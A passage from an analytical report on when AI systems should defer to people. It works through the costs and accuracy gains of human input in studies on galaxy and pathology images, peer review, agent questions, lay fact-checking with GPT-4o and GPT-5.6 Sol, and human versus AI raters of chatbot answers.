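Volunteers working alone had more than twice the loss of any other method on Galaxy Zoo, but they still helped the team. Over 70% of the images belonged to one class that was easy for the algorithm. With the cost of a human answer set at 0.1, the jointly trained system requested human answers less often for that class and more often for the harder ones. On one of the harder classes, its error rate was higher than the two-stage system's without human help but lower with it.

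It is easier to see where people go wrong on the cancer slides. Using two features of the images, the researchers found a region that held 10% of the slides but over 68% of the human errors, so a pathologist was about 19 times as likely to be wrong on a slide inside the region as on one outside it. The two-stage system was wrong on 29% of the slides in the region, and the jointly trained system on none. But the jointly trained system made more mistakes than the two-stage one on slides that people almost always got right. Overall, joint training reduced the loss by 2%.

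The sample of slides is too small to support much of this detail. A tenth of 127 slides is about 13, so going from 29% wrong to none means about four more correct slides. The researchers also found the region by fitting a decision tree to the errors, so errors would probably be less concentrated there in a new set of slides. The gains from joint training on the slides are statistically significant for the systems that learn a score directly, but some of the gains for the value-of-information systems are not. With missed cancers counted double, even the largest gap reached only p < 0.15. The Galaxy Zoo differences are all significant, so the evidence for an effect of model size comes mainly from them.

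### Language models that estimate the value of a question

Recent work applies the calculation to software agents, which often receive vague instructions. A request to book a flight to London, for example, leaves out the budget and the departure time, so the agent must guess or ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained models with a language model's estimates. The language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, predicts the answers to each candidate question, and revises its probabilities for each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest expected benefit if that benefit exceeds a fixed cost c, and otherwise acts without asking.

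The researchers tested the method on flight recommendation, online shopping, and guessing games about animals and diseases. They scored each approach by the value of its final action minus the cost of its questions. The method matched or beat the best of several tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 when each question cost 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 per question, it scored 1.38, below the best alternative's 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0.

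An agent with accurate estimates would on average do no worse than one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that the agent overestimated what the answers were worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal, so errors in the disease probabilities would have mattered most.

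*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a forecasting system asked for help less often as the fee for asking rose, as it should. The system could consult any of four outside experts, a term that in this literature covers other models as well as people. It consulted one every time when the fee was zero, 75.3% of the time at a fee of 0.4, 39.9% at 1.6, 13.7% at 3.2 and never at 6.4. At that fee, its cost per forecast was 4.183, the same as for a system that never asks, while always asking cost 8.898. Without the fee, always asking would have cost about 2.50, so always asking and never asking break even at a fee of about 1.69. The fee at which the system stopped asking entirely lies somewhere between 3.2 and 6.4, roughly two to four times the break-even fee.

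### Limits on asking and limits on error

Many recent systems limit the number of human answers they may use instead of assigning a cost to each one. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and rigour. The system could then obtain human ratings for a set number of aspects before predicting the paper's average reviewer score.

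When asked for the score directly, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model trained on the AI's ten ratings was off by about 0.7, and adding the human rating of one well-chosen aspect brought the error below 0.55. With two GPT models, human ratings of two or three aspects were enough for most selection rules to match a prediction from all ten human ratings. The researchers therefore say that 20% to 30% of the human information matches full human review. With the less accurate Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system needed four or five aspects.

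The largest improvement, from 1.91 to 0.7, came from learning how past ratings related to past scores. This required no human opinion of the new paper and doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

The best selection rules favoured aspects that affected the final score and whose human ratings were hard to predict from the AI's. Asking reviewers wherever they seemed likely to disagree with the AI worked less well, because a disagreement that barely changes the score is worth little, like the pathologist's answer on the 8% slide. Choosing the same aspects for every paper also worked better than choosing them paper by paper, because 3,400 papers were too few to estimate each rating's value for each paper.

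The reduction in human ratings is probably much larger than the reduction in reviewers' work. A language model extracted the ratings from complete reviews, so no reviewer answered a separate question about novelty. The researchers then averaged the ratings across each paper's reviewers. Someone who rates only novelty still has to read most of the paper, so giving three ratings out of ten could take nearly as much work as a full review. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment only approximates a system that asks people as it goes along.

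Pugnana and colleagues also use a limit, theirs on the share of cases that go to a person. They prove that the best policy is to ask a person whenever the expected reduction in error exceeds a threshold, the shadow price of an answer, which is set just high enough to stay within the limit.

They tested their method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, asking whether each patient was healthy. When the human answered only yes or no, the team was barely more accurate than the human alone, which fits the two-label result above. When the answer gave the share of physicians who had seen each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about 5%. But each of those answers drew on at least three physicians, and the team beat both the human and the algorithm only when it asked about at least 95% of the images. At that rate, the team costs almost as much as having people read every image.

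*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) minimises the cost of labelling data while limiting the error rate. It assigns each case to a cheap language model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on how uncertain the case is. It sets the two uncertainty thresholds using a sample with known answers, so that the error rate stays below the limit with high probability. On a set of mathematics problems with a 5% limit, the system cost 78.51% less than having people label everything. The researchers treat human labels as correct by definition, so a person's answer never counts as an error.

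Having a person label every case is expensive, so beating that baseline doesn't show that any of the human labels a system bought were worth their price. An error limit can also make a company buy too many human labels or too few. If the reasoning model is wrong on 6% of cases and the limit is 5%, the system has to buy human labels even if each one costs more than the mistakes it prevents. If the limit is 7%, the system may buy none, even where a cheap label would have corrected an expensive mistake.

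### Choosing whom to ask, and what to tell them

When several people are available, the system also has to predict how their answers will differ. In *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the system keeps a table for each person of how often they give each answer for each true class. It combines these tables with the algorithm's probabilities to predict everyone's answers, uses those predictions to choose a group, and asks only that group. In tests on two image datasets with 5 to 15 simulated people, the main version was about as accurate as a method that collects everyone's answers first, at a much lower cost.

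However, the main version ignores people's prices when it selects the group, and it always asks at least one person, so it could never show that the algorithm should decide alone. A second version stays within a budget of about a tenth of what asking everyone would cost on average, but loses some accuracy. Mallela and colleagues drew the prices at random, unrelated to skill. They also used algorithms that were right only 57% and 43% of the time, so weak that nearly any competent person would be worth asking.

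A person who makes predictable mistakes can be worth more than their accuracy suggests, because the mistakes can be corrected. Suppose a forecaster is always exactly three degrees too high and charges 2, while the algorithm's average squared error is 4. The forecaster's squared error of 9 plus the fee totals 11, so the algorithm should decide alone if the forecast is used unchanged. Subtracting three degrees removes the error and leaves only the fee of 2, which makes the forecaster the better choice. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, built a system that learns such corrections while it decides which experts to pay. An expert looks bad until the system has learned the correction, and it can't learn the correction if it stops asking. The system therefore gives extra credit to experts while its estimates of them are uncertain. On four streams of data,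 its total of squared error and fees was lower than that of seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

A system can also pay for information to give the expert. A bank might buy extra details of a transaction before a fraud analyst looks at it. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, the information is worth buying if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than its fee. The system should choose the expert and the information together, because the extra details can change which expert is best. In tests on two datasets, the paper's method had the lowest average loss, including fees, at every information fee tested.

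Some human answers are worth paying for because they can be used to train the algorithm. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) choose which biomedical questions to ask which experts, who each have their own fee, and use the answers to train a language model. They measured how much the model improved for the money spent, first with simulated experts and then with five members of a drug-development team. Such an answer can improve every later decision, so its fee is a fixed cost, like the cost of building a router. An expert who is too expensive to consult on each case may therefore still be worth hiring once.

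### Several agents and one person

All these methods treat the cost of an answer as known in advance. If several agents share one person, the cost depends on which other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, or work on other parts of the task. The model assigns separate costs to each search, to interrupting the manager, to the time it takes to answer, and to every period that a task remains unfinished.

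An agent with other work to do may gain by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one first, so the manager is interrupted but spends no time answering. Answering one agent delays the others, and how much that harms them depends on what they could do or find out in the meantime. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

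The proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person is always right and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed. Language-model agents rarely know this, and an agent that underestimates its chances will take up the manager's time with questions it could have answered itself.

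## Fact-checking: how a better algorithm shrinks the human contribution

In the image-tagging task, adding six units to a tiny neural network cut the gain from human help by almost a third. Replacing a large language model with a newer one can cut it much more. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how well people check facts with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The best team beat the algorithm alone by 1.6 percentage points. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that the lead would be only 0.4 points if the same people worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, before subtracting the cost of their time.

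### Human accuracy at each level of AI confidence

The statements come from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia passages and tables. Other annotators labelled each claim by checking it against Wikipedia. Agarwal and colleagues removed claims with language mistakes and claims whose truth changes over time, such as a living person's age. That left 41,969 statements, 65.4% of them true.

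The researchers asked GPT-4o, which had no internet access, whether each statement was true or false, and recorded how likely it was to answer with each word. They sorted these scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. The result, x, is calibrated: among statements with an x of 0.7, 70% are true. (In earlier sections, x stood for everything the router can see, but here it is only this number.) An algorithm that decides alone picks the likelier label, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which averages 73.3% over the whole database.

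The study's central quantity is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Agarwal and colleagues call it V(x). Since V(c) already stands for the team's net reward, we can write T(x) instead, in line with T, the average accuracy of an advised human. The rule for asking a person then becomes

T(x) − max(x, 1 − x) > c

If a person used the advice well, their accuracy would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the AI. Where T(x) is lower, people overrule the AI too often, and asking them lowers accuracy even if they work for free.

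In stage 1 of the experiment, in July 2024, the researchers estimated T(x). They recruited 1,501 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each participant judged 30 statements, for a total of 45,030 judgments. For each statement, participants saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, and then entered their own probability. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

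People were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI. At an x of 0.5, where the AI does no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time, but they did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. If people's time is free, the best policy is therefore to automate those statements.

For the statements that go to people, the researchers also asked whether to show the exact probability or something vaguer. The curve T(x) is lowest near the middle and rises towards both ends, which favours showing the exact number. People were right about 73% of the time when x was 0.24 and 79% when it was 0.81. If half the statements had an x of 0.24 and half had 0.81, and people saw only the average, about 0.53, the curve suggests they would be right less than 65% of the time.

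### Five policies in a second experiment

To predict people's accuracy under untested policies, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that it depends only on x. When someone reads that a statement has a 70% chance of being true, it must not matter whether the AI gave that statement 70% or whether 70% is the average for a group of statements at 50% and 90%, nor how the advice is worded. Under this assumption, the curve from stage 1 is enough to predict the accuracy of any mix of automation and advice.

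In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested the predictions in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies, for 80,000 judgments in total. They had registered the cut-offs in August, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Human time in the table is an average over all statements, counting automated ones as zero seconds.

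| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement | Difference from algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 73.3% | 0 s | – |
| Selective automation, with AI advice | 74.9% | 20.0 s | +1.6 points |
| Selective automation, without advice | 74.7% | 16.0 s | +1.4 points |
| People decide everything, with advice | 72.3% | 44.6 s | −1.0 points |
| People decide everything, with three-level advice | 72.5% | 44.6 s | −0.8 points |
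| People decide everything, without advice | 68.9% | 48.3 s | −4.4 points |

The algorithm alone is more accurate than people alone, so replacing it with people has no positive break-even cost. People improve the team's results only on the statements a router assigns to them. When people decided every statement, the algorithm's advice raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, still a percentage point below the algorithm's own. An organisation that had people decide every statement with advice would pay for 45 seconds of work on each one and get less accurate results than the algorithm produces alone.

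Under selective automation, advice made hardly any difference: the gap was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The algorithm has already decided the statements on which its advice would be informative. For the rest, it gives probabilities between 0.33 and 0.69, and people learn little from such advice.

The stage 1 curve predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 points, and it was also accurate at individual values of x. Under the three-level policy, participants saw only one of three probabilities: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81. They were right 73% of the time at 0.24 and 78% at 0.81, and the curve had predicted 73% and 79%. Most methods for learning to defer assume that a person's accuracy on a given kind of case is fixed, regardless of what the person knows about how the system chose the case. That approach would have predicted 61% and 74%, based on the participants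 who saw no AI probability.

The assumption fits the data worst where people had no advice and knew only that 65.4% of the statements were true. The curve predicted an accuracy of 67.3%, but they reached 68.9%, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. Without advice, participants' probabilities correlated with the AI's at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones, so people and the AI mostly relied on different information. If the correlations were much higher, x alone would predict human accuracy poorly, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models that situation directly.

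The other miss was that people who decided everything with advice were right 73.5% of the time in stage 1 but 72.3% in stage 2, where they also worked a little faster. This doesn't bear on the assumption, since both groups saw the same kind of advice. But it means that the particular participants or the length of the session can change accuracy by about one point, and the whole human contribution here is only 1.6 points.

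### Why people overruled a confident AI

Participants' answers suggest that they went wrong by trusting themselves too much rather than by trusting the AI too little. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false.

To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much participants changed their answers in response to their own evidence and to the AI's probability, and compared this with how much they should have. Removing the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI its proper weight would have added only 0.1. (Professional radiologists in an earlier experiment had the opposite problem.) These estimates rely on extra assumptions about how people combine evidence, which makes them less certain than the accuracy figures in the table.

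People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an x of 1 than on one with an x of 0.5. The researchers estimate that this made participants' own judgement only 0.1 points less accurate overall. The loss was 2.7 points on statements with an x below 0.25, but selective automation gives all of those to the AI anyway.

If people discount a confident AI, a designer might exaggerate its confidence, for instance by displaying 100% whenever x is at least 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that people advised this way would be right 74.7% of the time if they never noticed the exaggeration. Once they learned what the inflated numbers meant, their accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly lower than with honest numbers. Automating the confident cases gets the benefit without misleading anyone.

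The researchers also checked whether combining the two opinions would beat deferral, as it can in theory. They fitted a statistical formula to produce the best available classification from each participant's stated probability and the AI's. The formula was right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than selective automation with advice, although it needed a person to look at every statement.

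### The price of one more correct decision

Selective automation with advice took 20.0 seconds of human time per statement and added 1.6 points of accuracy. The time needed for one additional correct decision is therefore

20.0 seconds / 0.016 = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes

On 1,000 statements, people would work for about five and a half hours and the team would get 16 more right than the algorithm alone, which is roughly 20 minutes of work per extra correct answer. Given the sampling error in the 1.6-percentage-point gain, the true time could be anywhere from about 17 to 28 minutes. Without advice, people spend 16.0 seconds per statement for a gain of 1.4 percentage points, or about 19 minutes per extra correct answer.

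Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying at least $12 an hour, and the platform adds a fee of 33% for academics and non-profits or 43% for companies. At those rates, 21 minutes cost between $5.60 and $6, so selective automation with advice beats the algorithm alone if a correct decision is worth more than about $5.60. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median pay of news analysts, reporters and journalists was $62,200 a year in May 2025, or about $30 an hour, so 21 minutes of their time cost a little over $10 before overheads. But a journalist would probably be more accurate than the average participant, so each additional correct decision could still cost less.

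These prices leave out some of the experiment's costs. Participants earned a 35-cent bonus for every correct answer, including answers the algorithm would have got right without them. Of 1,000 statements, about 455 would go to people, who would get roughly 290 right and earn about $100 in bonuses. That adds about $6 to the price of each of the 16 additional correct decisions. The prices also leave out time spent on instructions and practice. The median participant in stage 1 took 44 minutes to finish, while judging 30 statements took about 23 minutes on average. A permanent team could spread its training over many more statements.

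A router that took the price into account would send people fewer statements and get more value for the money spent. People spent about 44 seconds on each statement, which costs about 20 cents at $12 an hour plus the academic fee. Their largest advantage is at an x of 0.5, where they are right 62% of the time and the algorithm 50%. The cut-off cost is therefore about 0.12 of the value of a correct decision, which equals 20 cents when a correct decision is worth about $1.60. Below that value, the algorithm should decide every statement, including those it gets right only half the time. If a correct decision is worth $4, c is 0.05, and people should judge only the statements with an x between roughly 0.40 and 0.61, estimated by drawing straight lines between the reported points on the curve.

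For many fact-checking organisations, the wage is also the wrong measure of what a fact-checker's time is worth. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% of 141 organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. If an editor can't hire, the right measure is the shadow price of the fact-checker's time, meaning the value of the other work they could do with it. The shadow price of spending 21 minutes on an obscure claim about a football season is high if a false health claim is spreading in the meantime.

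### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

T(x) describes people, so it can be reused with another AI. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assign a probability to each of 5,000 randomly chosen statements and calibrated the results. For each statement, they took the larger of the algorithm's accuracy, max(x, 1 − x), and human accuracy at that x, read off the stage 1 curve. The average of these values is the predicted accuracy of the best team. They needed no new participants, because changing the model changes only how often each value of x occurs.

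They repeated this for GPT-4o on the same statements. In the table, "word probabilities" are the model's probabilities of answering "true" or "false", as in the experiment. "Stated" means the model wrote out a number. The best team is selective automation with advice.

| Model and method | Algorithm alone | People decide everything, with advice | Best team | Share passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
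| GPT-4o, word probabilities | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol and web search, people still get 13.9% of the statements but add only 0.4 points (0.3 if calculated from the table's rounded figures). With GPT-4o, they add 2.3 points. This is more than the 1.6 points measured in stage 2, partly because the simulation uses the more accurate participants of stage 1.

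The human contribution falls faster than the share of statements passed to people because most of the statements Sol passes on have an x near 0.33 or 0.69, the edges of the range. People and the algorithm are almost equally accurate there, so it makes little difference who decides.

Even a small query cost cancels a gain this small. Sol gains its 0.4 points by asking about 139 of every 1,000 statements, so each question adds 0.029 correct decisions on average. If c is 0.03, asking all 139 questions is worse than asking none. With GPT-4o, the average in the same simulation is about 0.05 per question.

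If a correct decision is worth $10 and each question costs 20 cents, people working with GPT-4o add 23 correct decisions per 1,000 statements, worth $230, and cost about $90, for a net gain of $140. With Sol, they add correct decisions worth $40 and cost about $28, for a net gain of $12. Recruiting the people, training them and maintaining a router would easily cost more than this gain unless the organisation checks a huge number of statements.

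The cut-off cost doesn't fall, since people would still have a 12-point advantage on a statement that Sol scores at exactly 0.5. A router that accounts for the cost of asking could keep asking people about the few statements near 0.5 and stop asking about the rest. At a c of 0.03, it would ask only when x is between about 0.37 and 0.64, and most of the statements that the cost-free rule passes to people probably lie outside that range.

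Letting people make every decision is also more harmful with Sol. In the simulation, people advised by Sol would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 percentage points below Sol alone, whereas people advised by GPT-4o were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone.

The better model also costs money. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists promotional prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and OpenAI charges a cent for each web search. Checking a statement with two searches, 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost 10 cents. Switching from GPT-4o to Sol with web search raises accuracy by 13.1 points, so each additional correct decision would cost about 76 cents, compared with $5.60 or more from people. The token counts are a guess, but Sol's cost per statement would have to be about seven times higher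 before people became the cheaper way to improve on GPT-4o.

### How far to trust the estimate for Sol

Agarwal and colleagues originally planned to simulate only AIs less capable than GPT-4o. Simulating a much better model relies more heavily on the assumption that accuracy depends only on x. The 62% that people scored at an x of 0.5 comes from statements that GPT-4o, which couldn't search the web, could not classify with confidence. The participants could search the web, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements in stage 1, so some of their advantage probably came from access to Google. If Sol still can't classify a statement with confidence after a web search, a person with the same search engine probably can't either, in which case even 0.4 points is too high.

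Faulty labels create a second problem. The researchers checked 20 of the statements on which Sol's answer differed from the database label and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion holds in general, about 8 of Sol's 13.6 points of error come from faulty labels, and its real error rate is closer to 5%. Those 8 points are far larger than the human contribution of 0.4 points. Wrong labels also pull the calibrated probabilities towards the middle, because some of Sol's confident, correct answers are counted as mistakes. Sol's confidence then appears lower than it should, and more statements go to people.

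Expert labels on news claims can also be unreliable. In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had marked as true. They found that in 60% of these cases the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. When expert labels are wrong, an evaluation can credit people with correcting an AI that was right.

On the other hand, the way Sol reports its probabilities may understate what a team could achieve. GPT-4o lost almost six points of accuracy when it had to write out its probability as a number, and the researchers note that written probabilities often look rounded. They couldn't extract word probabilities from Sol. More finely graded probabilities might raise Sol's own accuracy and also help a router find the few statements on which people have a real advantage.

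### Different people, different statements

The estimate for Sol applies to ordinary US adults checking politically neutral statements against Wikipedia. Skill made a large difference even within this group. Agarwal and colleagues split the stage 1 participants by how well they did on their first 15 statements and estimated each group's curve from the other 15. With GPT-4o and selective automation, they predict 76.5% accuracy for the better half and 74.0% for the weaker half, compared with 73.3% for the algorithm alone. The gains are therefore 3.2 and 0.7 points. If both groups average 20 seconds per statement, each additional correct decision takes about 10 minutes of the better group's time and 48 minutes of the weaker group's. A short paid test would therefore be a cheap way to improve the team. The researchers didn't repeat this calculation for Sol.

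Professional fact-checkers may also know things that neither the participants nor the model could look up. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) describes professionals who used an inauthentic source only to show where a claim was spreading, not as evidence for it, and who noticed that the claim confused a ban on assault weapons with a ban on all guns. A reporter can also telephone the supposed speaker to check a statement. T(x) would be different for such people, so the automation range would have to change too. If a specialist were right 90% of the time whatever the AI's probability, the algorithm should decide alone only when x is below 0.1 or above 0.9. With a query cost of 0.05, the specialist would still be worth asking when x is between 0.15 and 0.85.

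## Checking chatbot answers: what human raters add to a more accurate AI rater

Companies that build chatbots pay people to rate the answers. They use the ratings to train the model to give answers like those that scored well, and to test whether a new version is better than the last. If raters miss false statements that sound right, training rewards the model for making more of them. Another AI can now do much of this rating, so a developer has to decide which answers, if any, people should still check.

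In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied whether to ask people or rely on the AI alone, using an AI rater that was more accurate than the human raters. When people rated the one in seven sentences on which the AI was least sure, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. Two follow-ups in 2026 tried the same approach on other tasks and found much smaller gains.

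### The sentences and the raters

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with faulty formatting, leaving about 33. The majority verdict was the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it was the AI's confidence. For example, if 24 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.73. The confidence scores, which can't fall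 below 0.5 because there are only two verdicts, were fairly well calibrated.

The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, chosen for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. They could search the web but saw nothing from the AI. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority votes, which is still below the AI's 87.7%.)

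### How the less accurate party adds value

The router in this study leaves a sentence to the AI if the AI's confidence is above 0.62, and people vote on the rest. In the table, the accuracies in the first row are calculated from the other two rows.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
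| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The sentences that confuse the AI are harder for people too, but people's accuracy drops by only 11 points, while the AI's drops by 32. As a result, people are more accurate than the AI on these 280 sentences, although they are less accurate overall. Using the human votes there gives 30 more correct labels than using the AI alone, which raises accuracy over the whole set by 1.6 points. Using the human votes on every sentence would give about 136 fewer correct labels.

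The threshold can easily be too high. The team stops beating the AI alone at a threshold of about 0.74, and the AI's confidence was 0.75 or below on 611 sentences. Asking people about twice as many sentences would therefore cancel the gain, which implies that the AI beats people by roughly nine points on the extra ones. A threshold of 0.62 is right only if human ratings are free, and any query cost should lower it.

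### Two hours of work for one more correct label

Jain and colleagues don't report what the gain costs, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Getting 5.5 ratings on each of 280 sentences takes 1,540 ratings. The raters averaged about 25 an hour, so the 30 additional correct labels took 61 hours of work, or about two hours per label. At about $17 an hour, Prolific's minimum for companies including its fee, each additional correct label costs about $35.

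In the lay fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, selective automation needed only 21 minutes of human time per additional correct decision, compared with about two hours here. People's advantage was smaller there, about 3.5 percentage points per statement compared with 11 here, but one person spent 44 seconds on each statement, while each sentence here took several people a total of 13 minutes. The two-hour estimate may be too low. In a later round that covered only sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or below, raters managed about 14 an hour, although most of them also had material from the AI to read. At that speed, the estimate rises to 3.6 hours.

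Most of the money pays for the extra ratings needed for a majority vote. In that later round, single ratings by people without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, which would give 19 more correct labels than the AI alone. At 25 ratings an hour, one rating per sentence takes 11 hours, or 35 minutes for each additional correct label. The remaining ratings take 50 hours and add 11 more correct labels, at about four and a half hours each. A developer who values a correct label at $20 should buy one rating per sentence and probably no more.

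Higher pay didn't improve accuracy much either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, accuracy on the 280 sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Whether $35 is too much depends on what the label is for. One wrong label among many thousands of training examples probably does little harm. A label in a permanent test set is worth more, because the developer reuses it for every new version of the chatbot.

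### A threshold chosen on the test data

The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds at which the team did best, and then reported the team's accuracy on the same sentences. They call the lack of a separate training set a key limitation. A threshold chosen this way does well partly by luck. If the AI happened to make unusually many mistakes at confidences just below 0.62, that threshold would do well because it hands those sentences to people, but the next batch of sentences may not have the same cluster of mistakes.

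The gain is small enough for this to matter. The paper's statistical test on the 280 sentences implies a standard error of about 11 correct labels on the gain of 30. That error doesn't account for the search for the threshold.

A range of thresholds beat the AI alone, which is somewhat reassuring. In a third round, with new human ratings, the best threshold was again between 0.62 and 0.72, and the team's lead over the AI was larger. But that round reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so any luck in where the AI's mistakes fell carried over, and only new sentences would test for it.

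### Showing raters the evidence but not the verdict

Before the third round, the researchers tested whether the AI could help the people who handle its difficult cases. Ten groups of about 72 people each rated the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or below. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, the quotations it selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One of these nine groups saw a "debate", in which the AI argued for both verdicts.

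On the 280 least certain sentences, people who saw the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. No other kind of help significantly raised accuracy, and the debate group scored 64.9%.

The verdict was a problem because people tended to follow it. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy works out at about 45%, compared with 61.5% for people without help. Raters who saw only the evidence scored 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, so they did at least as well as unaided raters in both cases. The verdict is a particularly poor guide on the sentences the router sends to people, because the AI is wrong on 40% of them.

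The statistical support for the evidence-only version is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.023, and with nine kinds of help compared, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in five.

The researchers then opened the evidence-only version to everyone who had taken part before, and 264 people joined. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the team to 91.3% overall, almost 70 more correct labels than the AI alone. These raters worked more slowly, at about 15 sentences an hour, but because the gain was larger, the estimated time per additional correct label fell to about an hour and a half. Many of them were no longer beginners, so this round can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of practice.

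### What changed when raters gained practice

The third round suggests that much of the improvement in accuracy came from practice. It drew on the same pool of people, who by then had done more fact-checking for this and other projects. Single ratings made without help were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 least certain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, nearly as often as ratings from people who had seen the evidence (75.1%). Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out rather than from learning.

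The AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The team scored 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. Showing the raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered single-rating accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and the team's accuracy to 88.9%.

The table compares how much time each team takes, using the average number of ratings an hour in each round. The times are rough estimates from the published figures, and the evidence-only row assumes 5.5 ratings per sentence.

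| Who rates the 280 sentences | Ratings per sentence | Team accuracy | Rater time per additional correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, majority vote | 5.5 | 89.3% | 2 hours |
| Evidence-only round, majority vote | 5.5 | 91.3% | 1.5 hours |
| Third round, no help, one rating | 1 | 89.7% | 34 minutes |
| Third round, no help, majority vote | 3.6 | 90.3% | 1.6 hours |

One experienced rater per sentence did slightly better than a vote among five or six beginners, with less than a fifth as many ratings. A developer would therefore do better to keep experienced raters than to hire more new ones, as long as the experienced raters don't cost several times as much.

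Practice also makes the router's estimate of human accuracy outdated. A threshold fitted to beginners will pass too few sentences to the same people a few months later. When the AI rater improves, the router should pass fewer sentences to people, so someone has to keep measuring both human and AI accuracy.

### Nine other sources of questions

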